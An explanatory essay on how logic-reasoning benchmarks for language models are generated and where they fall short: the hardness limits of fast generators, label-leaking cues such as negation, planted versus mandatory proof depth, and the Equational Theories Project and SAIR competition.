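An unlimited supply of problems does not keep a test difficult. In a comparison of 33 reasoning tests, Arkoudas and Batzoglou list two with no fixed size, ProntoQA and LogicInference. They rate both as highly saturated, meaning models already do so well on them that the scores are not very informative.

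Test makers can keep a generator secret so that developers can't train models on its problems, but then nobody else can check it for mistakes, which are common enough to matter. They can instead publish it and change its settings for each round of testing, for example by using new inference rules or longer proofs. The change has to be large enough that training on the old settings isn't sufficient to do well on the new ones. It also makes scores from different rounds harder to compare, unless test makers run the older models on the new test too.

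## Does a fast generator leave out the hard problems?

A test with a million problems needs a fast generator, and the need for speed restricts which problems the generator can label. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, proved that for many kinds of problem a fast generator has to leave some out. The proof assumes that NP and coNP, two classes of yes-or-no problems, are different, which most computer scientists accept.

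### NP and coNP

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. Satisfiability is in NP because any assignment that makes a formula true proves that the formula is satisfiable. A program can check such an assignment quickly, even if finding it takes years.

A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short certificate. The problem of deciding whether a formula is a tautology is in coNP, because one assignment that makes the formula false is enough to show that it isn't a tautology.

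"Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³, where n is the length of the problem. A truth table is not short in this sense because every extra letter doubles the number of rows.

Every tautology has a proof, but some may have only extremely long ones. If some proof system had a short proof for every tautology, NP would equal coNP. Most computer scientists believe that no such system exists, or equivalently, that NP ≠ coNP.

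A problem is NP-hard if a program can quickly translate every problem in NP into it. Satisfiability is the standard example.

### The generator's random bits are a certificate

Yehuda and colleagues define a generator as a program that makes random choices and outputs a problem of a requested length with its correct label. They call it efficient if it runs in polynomial time, and complete if it has some chance of producing every sufficiently long problem. They prove that if NP ≠ coNP, no generator for an NP-hard problem is both efficient and complete.

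For satisfiability, the proof goes like this:

1. A program that makes random choices reads a string of random bits. An efficient generator only has time to read a short string.
2. Suppose the generator outputs a formula F with the label "unsatisfiable". Anyone who has the bits can run the generator again and see it output F with the same label. The generator's labels are always correct, so this proves that F is unsatisfiable.
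3. The same goes for the label "satisfiable". Every formula the generator can produce therefore has a short certificate for its answer, whichever answer that is.
4. If the generator could produce every formula, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate. Satisfiability would be in coNP, and so would everything in NP, since all of it translates into satisfiability. NP and coNP would then be equal, which contradicts the assumption.

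The certificate only has to exist, so it doesn't matter that a real generator throws the bits away or that someone who sees only F can't recover them.

The third step also shows that the generator's own problems are easier as a class. Sorting them into "yes" and "no" is in both NP and coNP, and if the assumption holds, no NP-hard problem is in both.

For satisfiability, the formulas a fast generator leaves out are unsatisfiable. It can produce every satisfiable list of clauses by choosing an assignment first and then picking clauses that the assignment makes true. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is a tautology, so for a test of theorem proving, the missing problems are theorems. For example, a program that uses forward generation builds the proof first, so it can't produce a theorem whose shortest proof is too long to write in the time available.

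The Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time, was refuted in October 2026. This does not rule out the assumption, because the new algorithm described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) is still much slower than polynomial time.

A fast generator can still produce some very hard logic problems, though not all of them. For example, it can multiply two primes and output the question of whether the product has a factor between 2 and some number k. For 89 and 97 the product is 8,633, and the answer is yes if k is 90 and no if k is 80. The generator has the answer from the start because it chose the primes, but a solver has to find the factors, which takes far longer than multiplying when the primes are large. A propositional formula about binary digits can express the same question.

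Yehuda and colleagues also describe an extreme case, an NP-hard problem where almost every generated example can be answered from its first bit alone. They start with a set of strings that fast programs almost never produce. Each example is one bit followed by a string, and the answer is "yes" if the bit is 1 and the string is outside the set, or if the bit is 0 and the string is inside it. A fast generator's strings are nearly always outside the set, so the answer is nearly always "yes" when the bit is 1 and "no" when it is 0.

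This result is less secure than the main theorem because the published proof never shows that the set is NP-hard. Showing this looks difficult, since it would require a fast way to translate satisfiable formulas into members of the set, and that translation would seem to be a fast way of producing members.

### A database experiment

Yehuda and colleagues used a problem about database queries, called conjunctive query containment, to see what a fast generator does in practice. Query q covers query p if, for every possible database, q returns everything that p returns. For example, a query for all rows of a table covers a query for the rows whose first two entries are equal. Deciding whether one query covers another is a question about entailment, and it is NP-hard even for queries that only join conditions with "and".

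They began with random pairs of queries, p and q, chosen so that q covered p about half the time, and labelled them with the theorem prover Vampire. This was too slow for millions of pairs, so a program made 99 variants of each one, applying up to three random rewrites to get the first variant, up to three more to get the second, and so on. Each rewrite preserves the label. For instance, if q covers p, adding a condition to p only narrows its results, so q still covers it.

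Five small neural networks, each trained on 15 million pairs, averaged 94.2% accuracy on 500,000 new pairs that the same program made from new seeds. Their accuracy was lower on two other test sets, which a solver had labelled directly. One contained all 537,477,120 pairs in which each query has two conditions, and always answering "does not cover" would score over 90% on it. Accuracy was lowest on the other, which had 250,000 pairs with ten conditions in p and eight in q, and about equal numbers of the two answers.

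Yehuda and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned to exploit some property of the generation method. They do not identify the property, but their list of rewrites suggests it may be the relative lengths of the queries. When q covers p, the rewrites can add conditions to p and remove them from q. When q does not cover p, they can add conditions to q but not to p. Over dozens of rewrites, the resulting difference in length could reveal a good deal about the label.

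Query size may also explain part of the drop. The paper gives the maximum number of conditions in p as ten in one place and eight in another. If eight is correct, the second test set had larger queries than any training seed, and neural networks often do worse on problems larger than those they trained on.

The experiment shows that testing a model on new problems from the same generator can fail to reveal that it has learned the wrong thing. It doesn't test the theorem itself, since lopsided rewrites could mislead a network even if NP and coNP were equal.

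### First-order logic has a stricter limit

For full first-order logic, any generator must leave out some problems, however slow it is, and the proof of this needs no unproved assumption. A program can list every theorem by going through all possible proofs in order of length, but no program can list every non-theorem. If one could, we could decide whether any given formula is a theorem by running both programs and waiting for the formula to appear in one of the lists. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this for every formula.

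Running a generator on every possible string of random bits lists everything it can generate. If its negative labels are always correct, its negative examples cannot include every non-theorem. A generator with a finite model finder can cover every non-theorem that has a finite countermodel, so the non-theorems it must miss have only infinite countermodels.

A time limit also makes the generator miss theorems. Suppose it could produce every theorem of length n within a time limit that we can calculate from n. We could then decide whether any first-order formula is a theorem by running the generator on every string of bits it has time to read and checking whether the formula appears. No algorithm can decide this for every formula, so any such limit, however long, excludes some theorems.

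Test makers usually avoid all this by restricting the logic. *LogicSkills* limits formulas to two variables, and Juran and colleagues allow only predicates about single objects. In both fragments, every non-theorem has a finite countermodel. But these tests leave out a lot of ordinary mathematics. For example, two variables are not enough to say that "less than" is transitive, and predicates about single objects can't express "less than" at all.

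### Cues that give away the label

A generator that can produce every problem may still produce a misleading test. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studied problems made up of facts, if–then rules and a statement that may or may not follow from them. A program can label these problems quickly by applying the rules until they yield no new facts, so the theorem about NP-hard problems does not apply.

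Two methods, Rule-Priority and Label-Priority, generated the problems. Rule-Priority picks facts and rules at random, then works out what follows. Label-Priority first decides which statements will be true and which false, then picks facts and rules that fit. Each method can produce every problem in the space.

Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on hundreds of thousands of examples from each method. It did very well on new problems from the method it had trained on, but often badly on problems from the other:

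| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy at depth 3 | Accuracy at depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 96.0% | 57.3% |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 54.2% | 69.2% |

Training on both methods together didn't solve the problem. At depth 6, the resulting model scored 95.6% on new problems from the mixture but 55.2% on a slightly altered version of Label-Priority that gave statements more alternative proofs.

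BERT was large enough for the task. When Zhang and colleagues set its parameters by hand so that each layer applied the rules once, it solved every problem. Ordinary training had led the model to a different method that worked almost as well on the training distribution.

The model used the number of rules as one cue. Adding a rule cannot make a provable statement unprovable, so statements are more likely to be provable when there are more rules. In the Rule-Priority data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of problems with 80. When Zhang and colleagues balanced the labels for each number of rules up to 80, accuracy on Label-Priority problems at depth 6 rose from 57.3% to 68.1%.

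Balancing one cue took ten times as many generated examples, and balancing several at once is much harder. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% had the answer "true". The share rose to 97.5% among those that also had a certain average rule length, and to 99.1% among those that had 58 rules as well. To balance that last group, the generator would need to produce at least 55.6 times as much data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing every cue is infeasible.

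Some cues are much simpler, such as negation. Juran and colleagues found that in ProofWriter's test set, 96% of the conclusions that contradict the premises contain a negation, compared with 7% of those that follow from them. Leaving aside undetermined problems, a program that answered "contradiction" whenever the conclusion contained a negation would get only 22 of the 400 problems they used wrong, scoring 94.5% without using the premises.

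The same trick scores 86.4% on English versions of problems from TPTP and 77.3% on QMLTP, a library of modal logic problems. It scores between 50% and 60% on the other tests examined, including FLD×2 and ProverQA. A likely cause of the high scores is that false statements are easy to make by negating provable ones. If most of the provable statements are positive, a negation then signals that a statement is false.

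This cue initially misled Juran and colleagues. In one training experiment, a set of examples seemed to improve accuracy on QMLTP by 11 percentage points. After they balanced the negations, the gain fell to 5 points, with an interval that included zero.

One way to look for cues is to train a simple classifier on the conclusions alone. Juran and colleagues did this with their own data, which has three labels, and the classifier scored 48%, compared with 33% for chance. It beat chance because their inference rules could not refute a general statement such as "all A are B", so no such statement was labelled a contradiction. Adding two rules reduced the classifier's score to 39%.

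A model has to learn a cue before it can use it. BERT had many chances to learn the rule-count cue, while a general-purpose model that never trained on this kind of data had few. The negation cue is riskier, because a model that simply tends to reject negative statements would score higher. Neither cue helps much in writing a proof, since knowing that a conclusion probably follows does not show how to derive it.

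### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem of Yehuda and colleagues shows that a fast generator can't cover all problems of every length, but no test needs it to. The theorem doesn't establish how many problems the generator misses, and they could be a tiny share of the total. It has no practical effect on small problems like ProofGrid's, which a program can label by checking every combination of true and false values.

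A slow search can still label larger problems correctly if there aren't too many of them. At an hour each, 400 problems would take one processor about 17 days, and a hundred processors would finish them in four hours. A million problems would take one processor 114 years. The theorem is therefore mainly a problem for training sets, which is how Yehuda and colleagues present it. They also say it does not limit what neural networks could learn from better data.

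In practice, a time limit causes a similar bias. A generator that drops every problem its solver can't settle in ten seconds leaves out problems that are hard for that solver, but these need not be hard for a language model. For example, the pigeonhole principle says that if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share one. People see this immediately, but when it is written as a propositional formula, every proof by resolution, the rule behind most SAT solvers, is exponentially long. A collection could lose problems like this even though a model might solve them with a short argument of a different kind.

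A test can also use problems whose answers aren't known in advance. Printing random formulas is fast and can cover every formula. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to generators that also supply the answer. A checker like the SAIR judge could then accept either a proof or a countermodel from the language model. But when nobody submits a valid proof or countermodel, the test makers can't tell whether the model missed a short proof or no short proof exists.

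## Does a problem labelled as five steps need five steps?

FLD×2 and similar collections measure difficulty by planted depth, which is the length of the proof the generator built the problem from. But the same premises may allow a shorter proof or a completely different one.

### One chain with 42 proofs

Suppose a generator plants a proof that uses modus ponens five times. The premises are

a, a → b, b → c, c → d, d → e, e → f

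and the goal is f. If modus ponens is the only rule, there is only one way to reach the goal. The formula f can only come from e and e → f, e can only come from d and d → e, and so on back to a. Juran and colleagues, who discuss this chain, call a step mandatory if it occurs in every proof of the goal. Here all five steps are mandatory.

Now add a second rule, hypothetical syllogism, which derives A → C from A → B and B → C. It lets a reasoner join two implications before using either of them. Here are three of the proofs this allows, with the formula that each step derives:

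```
from the left     b,    c,    d,    e,    f
from the right    d→f,  c→f,  b→f,  a→f,  f
in pairs          b,    b→d,  d→f,  d,    f
```

Each proof has five steps and uses all six premises, but the proofs from the left and from the right have no step in common. Even their last steps differ, because one gets f from e and e → f and the other gets it from a and a → f. No step occurs in every proof, so the number of mandatory steps falls from five to zero.

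There are 42 minimal proofs, meaning proofs from which no step can be removed. The six premises form a row, and each step merges two neighbours until only f is left. The number of ways to do this is the Catalan number C₅, from the same sequence that counts the shapes of PropL's formulas. Only 14 of the 42 proofs include the step that derives b from a and a → b, which looks like the obvious way to begin.

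"Depth" can therefore mean several things, even for a problem this simple. The planted depth and the length of the shortest proof are both five. The shallowest proof has only three levels, because the first three steps of the proof in pairs don't depend on each other. The number of mandatory steps is zero because no particular step is required, although every proof needs at least five steps and all the premises.

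Sometimes the recorded proof is longer than it needs to be. ProofGrid includes proofs that the prover Vampire found, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou show that one with a depth of 12 can be replaced by a direct proof of eight steps. They use these depths only for a task in which the model checks the given proof, where the length of that proof matters. They state no depth for the matching proof-writing task, since a model may find a simpler proof.

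### What happens when the rules change

A mandatory step occurs in every proof, so checking the steps of any one proof is enough to find them all. Juran and colleagues' program takes one proof and forbids each of its steps in turn, deriving everything it can without that step. If it can no longer reach the goal, the step is mandatory.

Whether a problem needs all five steps depends on the calculus. Adding rules to a calculus can make a mandatory step avoidable, but not the reverse. Suppose a calculus C′ has all the rules of C and some new ones. Every proof in C is also a proof in C′, so if a proof in C avoids a step, the same proof avoids it in C′.

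If an audit finds that a problem does not require a certain step, the finding also holds for any reasoner with additional rules, but such a reasoner may be able to avoid a step that the audit found mandatory. When Juran and colleagues added rules that perform two ordinary steps at once, the average number of mandatory steps fell from 11.1 to 8.7. The ranking of problems stayed fairly similar, with a rank correlation of .83.

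Some problems have no mandatory step, whatever the choice of rules, because separate sets of premises can prove the same conclusion. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, give an example in which Emma can enter a vault with a PIN, a fingerprint or a security escort. The PIN and escort arguments have no premise in common, so no premise is necessary for the conclusion. In the chain from a to f, by contrast, every premise is necessary and only the order of the steps can vary.

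Counting necessary premises is therefore a useful second measure. It needs only a solver that can check whether a set of premises implies the conclusion, so it does not depend on how a step is defined.

### An audit of existing collections

In November 2026, Juran and colleagues published an audit of eight reasoning datasets. One of them is ZebraLogic, a collection of grid puzzles in which the solver works out, for example, who lives in which house. Another is a set of Blocksworld problems, where the equivalent of a mandatory step is an action that every plan must include. These are the averages:

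| Dataset | Problems audited | Stated depth | Shortest proof or plan | Mandatory steps | Problems with no mandatory step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | 300 | 5 | 5.05 | 4.74 | 0.7% |
| FLD×2, depth 5 | 400 | 5 | 3.08 | 2.08 | 18% |
| FLD×2, all depths | 400 | 2.0 | 1.65 | 0.98 | 40% |
| ZebraLogic, single cells | 400 | none | at most 3.48 | 0.84 | 71% |
| Blocksworld | 501 | none | 7.6 | 6.3 | 0% |

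ProofWriter does well because of how RuleTaker, the collection it builds on, was labelled. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) labelled each provable conclusion with the depth of its shallowest proof, so the label cannot overstate the depth needed. Many steps could still be optional, because two equally shallow proofs might share no steps, but in the audit about 94% of the steps in the shortest proofs were mandatory.

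Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) recorded every proof of every question in *ProofWriter* and found more than 3,000 proofs for some depth-5 questions. This seems to contradict a comparison table by Wu and colleagues, which lists one path per problem for ProofWriter. Juran and colleagues found that 85–90% of the facts given in ProofWriter's problems are never used, so the problems are simpler than their length suggests.

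FLD×2's generator builds proofs by joining random rules. The procedure Morishita and colleagues describe doesn't check whether a later step undoes an earlier one, so a proof could combine F and G into F ∧ G and then derive F from it again, adding two unnecessary steps.

The size of a step also varies in FLD×2. Its rules include compound ones such as syllogism, which could be split into smaller steps. Morishita and colleagues included these rules on purpose, because language models struggle to build long proofs from small steps. As a result, two proofs of the same length can involve different amounts of work.

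Part of the gap between FLD×2's stated depth and the audit's figures comes from counting steps differently. FLD×2 counts going from a general statement to a particular case as a step, such as from "everything green is heavy" to "if this stone is green, it is heavy", but the audit does not. Without these steps, the average stated depth of the depth-5 problems is 4.35. Counted this way, the shortest proofs are about as long as stated up to depth 4, but about half of the depth-5 problems can be proved in fewer steps than stated.

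The number of mandatory steps grows much more slowly than the labelled depth. It averages 0.84 at depth 1, 1.20 at depth 3 and 2.08 at depth 5, while the average number of minimal proofs rises from 1.02 to 3.56. Using FLD×2's own rules, including contraposition, lowers the average number of mandatory steps at depth 5 to 1.37.

However, these figures leave out 35% of FLD×2's depth-5 problems. Some need temporary assumptions and others contain "there exists" statements, and the audit's calculus can handle neither. The omitted problems may well require more steps than the ones it could analyse.

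ProofWriter's 4.74 and FLD×2's 2.08 are also measured on different scales. In the calculus for ProofWriter, a step apparently applies a rule to facts and cannot join two rules together. Otherwise many five-level proofs would shrink, as the chain from a to f does, and the shallowest proofs would not average exactly 5.00 levels. The calculus for FLD×2 allows implications to be joined, because FLD×2's own proofs do this. It is reasonable to judge each collection by something close to its own rules, but some of the difference between the two figures comes from the rules rather than the problems.

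In ZebraLogic, 71% of the audited cells have no mandatory step. This 71% is made up of 33% that can be solved by several routes from the same clues, 6% that have several sufficient sets of clues, and 32% that are already given or take a single step. The puzzles are well made, since each full solution requires every clue. But a model can fill in a cell correctly while ignoring most of the interactions between clues, so accuracy on single cells is weak evidence that it can handle those interactions.

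In ProverQA, many of the worked solutions use premises that the conclusion does not need:

| ProverQA difficulty | Problems where fewer of the cited premises are enough |
|---|---|
| Easy | 8% |
| Medium | 30% |
| Hard | 54% |

This result is more reliable than the step counts because it does not depend on a choice of rules. The effect is also largest for the problems labelled hard, which suggests that some of them are not actually hard. The corrected version of FOLIO, which uses stories written by people, has less redundancy. Its conclusions need 4.1 of 6.6 premises on average, and 93% of the problems have only one minimal set of premises.

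Questions outside logic can also need fewer steps than their labels suggest. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines questions such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four people watched together as the cake was moved, that one event is enough to answer the question. At the deepest level of three existing tests, only 36.2%, 6.6% and 2.5% of questions needed a separate event for each layer of belief.

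You and colleagues then wrote questions in which every layer does need its own event. Four language models averaged 73.5% on one-layer questions and 20.0% on four-layer questions. People got 6.7% of the four-layer questions right, compared with 41.7% of control questions that had the same nesting but an easier route to the answer. The participants could not reread the stories, so memory probably explains part of the low scores, but it affected both kinds of question.

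### Building problems without shortcuts

The simplest way to get problems that need every planted step is to generate many and discard those that don't. This works for short proofs. Juran and colleagues found that among forward-generated problems with eight steps, every step was needed in 52% of those in propositional logic and 50% of those in monadic logic, where each predicate describes a single object. With 30 steps, the figures fell to 5% and 15%.

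The decline is roughly what we would see if each added step had an 8% chance of creating a shortcut. The chance of having no shortcut would then be about 51% for eight steps (0.92⁸) and about 8% for 30 steps (0.92³⁰). Removing distractors does not eliminate a shortcut inside the planted proof, such as the one in the chain from a to f.

Juran and colleagues therefore wrote a program, ProofPlant, that avoids known shortcuts while it builds the proof:

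1. It starts from the goal and picks a rule that could produce it. The premises of that rule become new goals, and the program continues until the proof has the requested steps.
2. Before adding a rule, it checks a list of patterns known to contain a shortcut. If the new rule would complete one of these patterns, the program picks another.
3. It fills in the letters or names, adds any distractors, and asks a solver for the label.
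4. It tests whether every planned step is mandatory. If so, it outputs the problem with a certificate. If not, it adds the pattern that caused the shortcut to its list and tries again.

The initial list for propositional logic has only six patterns. One is a modus ponens step that takes its "if" part from another modus ponens step. It is on the list because a reasoner can join the two implications instead. Listing it rules out the chain from a to f and any other chain of that kind.

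In one problem that ProofPlant built, the premises are:

- Either Nora is happy or Kenji is calm.
- Jonas studies law.
- If Tara drinks tea, then Grace is busy.
- Grace is not busy.
- If Jonas studies law, then if Tara does not drink tea, Nora is not happy and Bob is tired.

The goal is "Kenji is calm". The proof has five steps:

1. Grace is not busy, so Tara does not drink tea.
2. Jonas studies law, so if Tara does not drink tea, Nora is not happy and Bob is tired.
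3. From steps 1 and 2, Nora is not happy and Bob is tired.
4. Therefore, Nora is not happy.
5. Either Nora is happy or Kenji is calm, so Kenji is calm.

This is the only minimal proof in the stated calculus, so all five steps are mandatory. Suppose we add contraposition, which turns "if Tara drinks tea, then Grace is busy" into "if Grace is not busy, then Tara does not drink tea". Modus ponens on this new implication gives the result of step 1 another way, so step 1 is no longer mandatory. The number of mandatory steps has fallen, but the problem is no easier for a person.

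The certificate contains the proof and a list of its mandatory steps. A separate checker, which shares no code with ProofPlant, verifies each step and then confirms that the goal is unreachable without that step.

ProofPlant succeeded on 99–100% of requests for propositional and monadic problems with 20 to 60 steps. Its advantage over filtering, which generates problems forward and discards the failures, is mostly speed. At 30 steps, ProofPlant took 0.058 seconds on average to produce a usable propositional problem and filtering took 0.27 seconds, so filtering is wasteful at this length but still possible.

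Requiring every step to be mandatory also excludes some good problems. From "Rex is a dog", "all dogs are mammals" and "all mammals are animals", a reasoner can conclude that Rex is an animal through either "Rex is a mammal" or "all dogs are animals". Both proofs take two steps, so neither contains a mandatory step. If the calculus has a rule for combining the two general statements, ProofPlant cannot use this problem. Such arguments are common in ordinary reasoning, so a test made only of certified problems does not represent deduction in general.

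### Does depth predict errors?

Juran and colleagues gave three models 600 certified monadic problems with 1 to 20 mandatory steps. The table shows the share of correct answers on the 407 problems whose conclusion follows from the premises or contradicts them:

| Mandatory steps | 1–3 | 4–7 | 8–12 | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 29 | 73 | 139 | 166 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning effort | .89 | .40 | .13 | .10 |
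| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | .90 | .45 | .22 | .13 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | .99 | .95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b falls sharply as problems get deeper, and extra reasoning effort helps only a little. On the deepest problems, it scores well below the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels, because it usually answers that the premises do not settle the question. In every error that Juran and colleagues traced by hand, the premise the model identified as missing was in the text.

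The same habit inflates its score on the other 193 problems, where the premises do leave the answer undetermined. All the models got 97–99% of these right, but a model that calls almost every deep problem undetermined will do well on them without examining them properly.

Deeper problems also have more premises, and the longer text seems to contribute to the errors, but it does not explain all of them. Among problems with fewer than 15 premises, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy still fell from .58 on those with up to seven mandatory steps to .17 on those with 13 or more.

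The experiment cannot show whether the number of mandatory steps matters more than the length of the shortest proof, because the two are always equal in these problems. They differ in FLD×2, which gives some evidence. There, gpt-oss-120b did better on problems where more of the shortest proof was mandatory, after accounting for the proof's length and some other factors. Having several routes to the answer apparently made problems harder for it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed no clear effect. Counting mandatory steps is therefore useful for checking what a problem requires, but the count is not always a better measure of difficulty than the length of the shortest proof.

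Other features of a problem can matter as much as depth. In FLD×2, gpt-oss-120b solved 77.4% of the problems whose recorded proof used no general statement, but 44.4% of those whose proof used one. Among problems with the same stated length, its accuracy was 20 to 40 percentage points lower when the proof used a general statement. The rewording experiment suggested that the ambiguous "something" in FLD×2's English may explain a small part of this gap.

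Irrelevant rules can also make a problem harder without adding any steps. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) generated problems with planted depths of 5, 10, 15 and 20 and up to 20 irrelevant rules. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, a small open model, fell from 76.7% with no irrelevant rules to 50.4% with 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.0% overall and was about as accurate at depth 20 as at depth 5, so a planted depth of 20 is no longer enough to challenge a strong model.

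A depth label is most informative when researchers compare problems from the same generator and keep everything else fixed. It is a poor guide to which of two collections is harder. Juran and colleagues' certified set includes 407 problems whose conclusion either follows from the premises or contradicts them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no mistakes on these, even on the 166 with at least 13 mandatory steps. On FLD×2 problems of the same two kinds, which are much shorter, it got 9.5% of its readable answers wrong.

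## What happened when 22 million Lean-checked implications became a test?

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, started the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to explore how large groups of people and programs could do mathematics together. The project covered the 4,694 equations, or laws, that use a magma's operation at most four times in total. The goal was to determine, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether the first implies the second, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. Lean had checked a proof or a refutation for each one by 14 April 2025, as Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Equational Theories Project*.

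There were too many contributions to check by hand, so contributors submitted them in Lean, and nobody had to trust anyone else's program. Automated theorem provers quickly found enough proofs to establish all the true implications. Small operation tables and simple formulas refuted most of the false ones. For example, the operation x ◇ y = 2x + 2y modulo 3 shows that a commutative operation need not be associative, because (x ◇ y) ◇ z = x + y + 2z but x ◇ (y ◇ z) = 2x + y + z. A program can compare these coefficients without filling in a table.

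Perhaps two dozen false implications needed delicate constructions of their own. The hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

### A false implication and a true one

Tao's announcement of a later competition, which the SAIR Foundation hosts, includes this problem. Suppose that

x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (z ◇ w) ◇ w

for all x, y, z and w. Does it follow that x ◇ (y ◇ x) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z?

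It does not. Take the set {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, let 3 ◇ 3 = 1 and 1 ◇ 4 = 2, and let every other product be 0. The left side of the first equation is always 0, because y ◇ z is 0, 1 or 2, and any product with one of those on the right is 0. The right side is also always 0, because multiplying twice by the same element never gives anything else. But with x = y = 3 and z = 4, the second equation fails:

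- x ◇ (y ◇ x) = 3 ◇ 1 = 0
- (x ◇ y) ◇ z = 1 ◇ 4 = 2

A search through all tables with two or three elements would miss this, since every counterexample has at least five. The first equation makes every product x ◇ (y ◇ z) equal to the same element, 0. If the second equation fails, then 0, x ◇ y and (x ◇ y) ◇ z are three different products, and y and z must be two further elements that are not products.

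For a true implication, *Rózsa* uses the hypothesis x ◇ ((y ◇ z) ◇ w) = x and the target ((a ◇ b) ◇ c) ◇ d = a. One proof goes like this:

1. Replace w in the hypothesis with (u ◇ v) ◇ t. By the hypothesis itself, (y ◇ z) ◇ ((u ◇ v) ◇ t) is just y ◇ z, so x ◇ (y ◇ z) = x.
2. Replace z in this new law with u ◇ v. By the new law, y ◇ (u ◇ v) is just y, so x ◇ y = x.
3. The operation therefore always returns its left-hand input, and ((a ◇ b) ◇ c) ◇ d = (a ◇ b) ◇ c = a ◇ b = a.

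The first two steps apply a law to an expression and to part of that expression, then compare the results. Provers find new laws by systematically searching for such overlaps.

### Proofs are always finite, but counterexamples may not be

By Birkhoff's completeness theorem, every true implication between equations has a finite proof that only replaces equals with equals. An exhaustive search for proofs therefore eventually succeeds on every true implication.

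Every false implication has a counterexample, but it may have to be infinite. One general construction takes all the expressions built from variables and the operation, and treats two as the same element if they can be proved equal from the hypothesis. The resulting magma satisfies the hypothesis but not the target equation, and it may be infinite. No algorithm can decide every implication between equations, although the project settled all the pairs on its list.

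The true implications have a complete proof procedure, but finite search cannot settle every false one. *Less Is More* (Cázares, 2026), a study of prompts for the competition, states the opposite on both points.

Bolan and colleagues found either 820 or 822 pairs that hold in every finite magma but fail in some infinite one. The uncertainty came from one implication and its mirror image, which nobody could settle for finite magmas. The question was whether

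x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)) implies x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x.

In December 2026, *Finite-case Equational Theories Project complete!* (theHigherGeometer, 2026) reported that researchers using AI had found a finite counterexample with 377 elements, and soon others with as few as 197. The number of pairs is therefore 820. Even the 197-element table has 38,809 entries, so a finite counterexample can exist but be far too large for an ordinary table search to find.

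### How ten thousand theorems label 22 million pairs

Of the 22,028,942 implications, 8,173,585 (37.1%) are true, but only 10,657 needed a direct proof. The others follow from those in two ways. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, so 14 theorems that link 15 laws in a chain give 105 implications. A theorem also stays true if you reverse the order of every product in it. Since x = x ◇ y implies x = x ◇ x, the mirror image x = y ◇ x does too.

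Most of the true implications come from a single group of laws. Of the 4,694 laws, 1,496 are equivalent to x = y, which means they hold only in magmas with one element. Every equation holds in a one-element magma, so each law in this group implies every other law, whether or not that law is in the group. That gives 1,496 × 4,693 = 7,020,728 true implications, or 86% of all the true ones. A program that answered "true" exactly when the first law belongs to this group would be right about 94.8% of all pairs without reading the second law.

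Some of these laws are easy to spot. If one side is a single variable that does not occur on the other side, as in x = y ◇ z, the law forces all elements to be equal. The law x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z) also forces all elements to be equal, but this is hard to see, and every known proof of it started from a computer search. A model that missed this fact could get thousands of questions wrong.

A single magma can also supply many false labels. One that satisfies 1,000 of the laws and violates the other 3,694 refutes 1,000 × 3,694 = 3,694,000 implications. Known implications yield further refutations. If A implies B but not C, then B cannot imply C, because A would then imply C.

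The 22 million labels therefore amount to far fewer than 22 million independent tests. A random sample of pairs can still give a fair estimate of a model's accuracy on the whole collection. But the collection is weaker evidence of how well a model would handle other laws, because a model could do well by knowing a modest number of facts about these 4,694. Training and test questions are also hard to keep separate. If a model has trained on "A implies B" and "B implies C", it could work out the answer to "A implies C" by combining them, even though that question is new.

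Ma and colleagues found a clear case of this dependence while testing their solver. Twelve of the problems it could not solve had the same hypothesis, x = (y ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ z). After they added one counterexample to the program, a nine-element table, it solved all twelve, so the twelve-problem increase in its score reflected only one new counterexample.

### Stage 1: true or false, with a cheat sheet

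In March 2026, Tao and Damek Davis launched the SAIR competition to find out how much of the project's knowledge would fit into a short text. In Stage 1, contestants wrote a cheat sheet of at most 10 kilobytes. A language model read the sheet and two equations, then answered "true" or "false" to whether the first equation implied the second. According to the announcement, cheap models got about 50% right without a sheet, which is no better than chance, and about 55–60% with a good one.

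Cázares tested more than 40 prompts, mostly on gpt-oss-120b. Without a cheat sheet, the model correctly answered 91.7% of the true cases and 92.3% of the false ones in the "normal" set of 1,000 public problems. Half of those problems are true and half are false. If they are otherwise a random selection, the rule about one-element laws would score about 93% on them. The model's score therefore doesn't show whether it did more than recognise such laws.

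The hard3 set has 400 harder problems, 195 of them true. The model scored 59.75% on this set without a cheat sheet. It answered "true" 72% of the time, so it judged 82.6% of the true cases correctly but only 38.0% of the false ones. Cázares's best prompt raised the overall score to 79.25%, with 95.9% on true cases and 63.4% on false ones. Part of this gain may come from selection, because Cázares chose which prompts to test in full by their scores on smaller samples, including samples from hard3.

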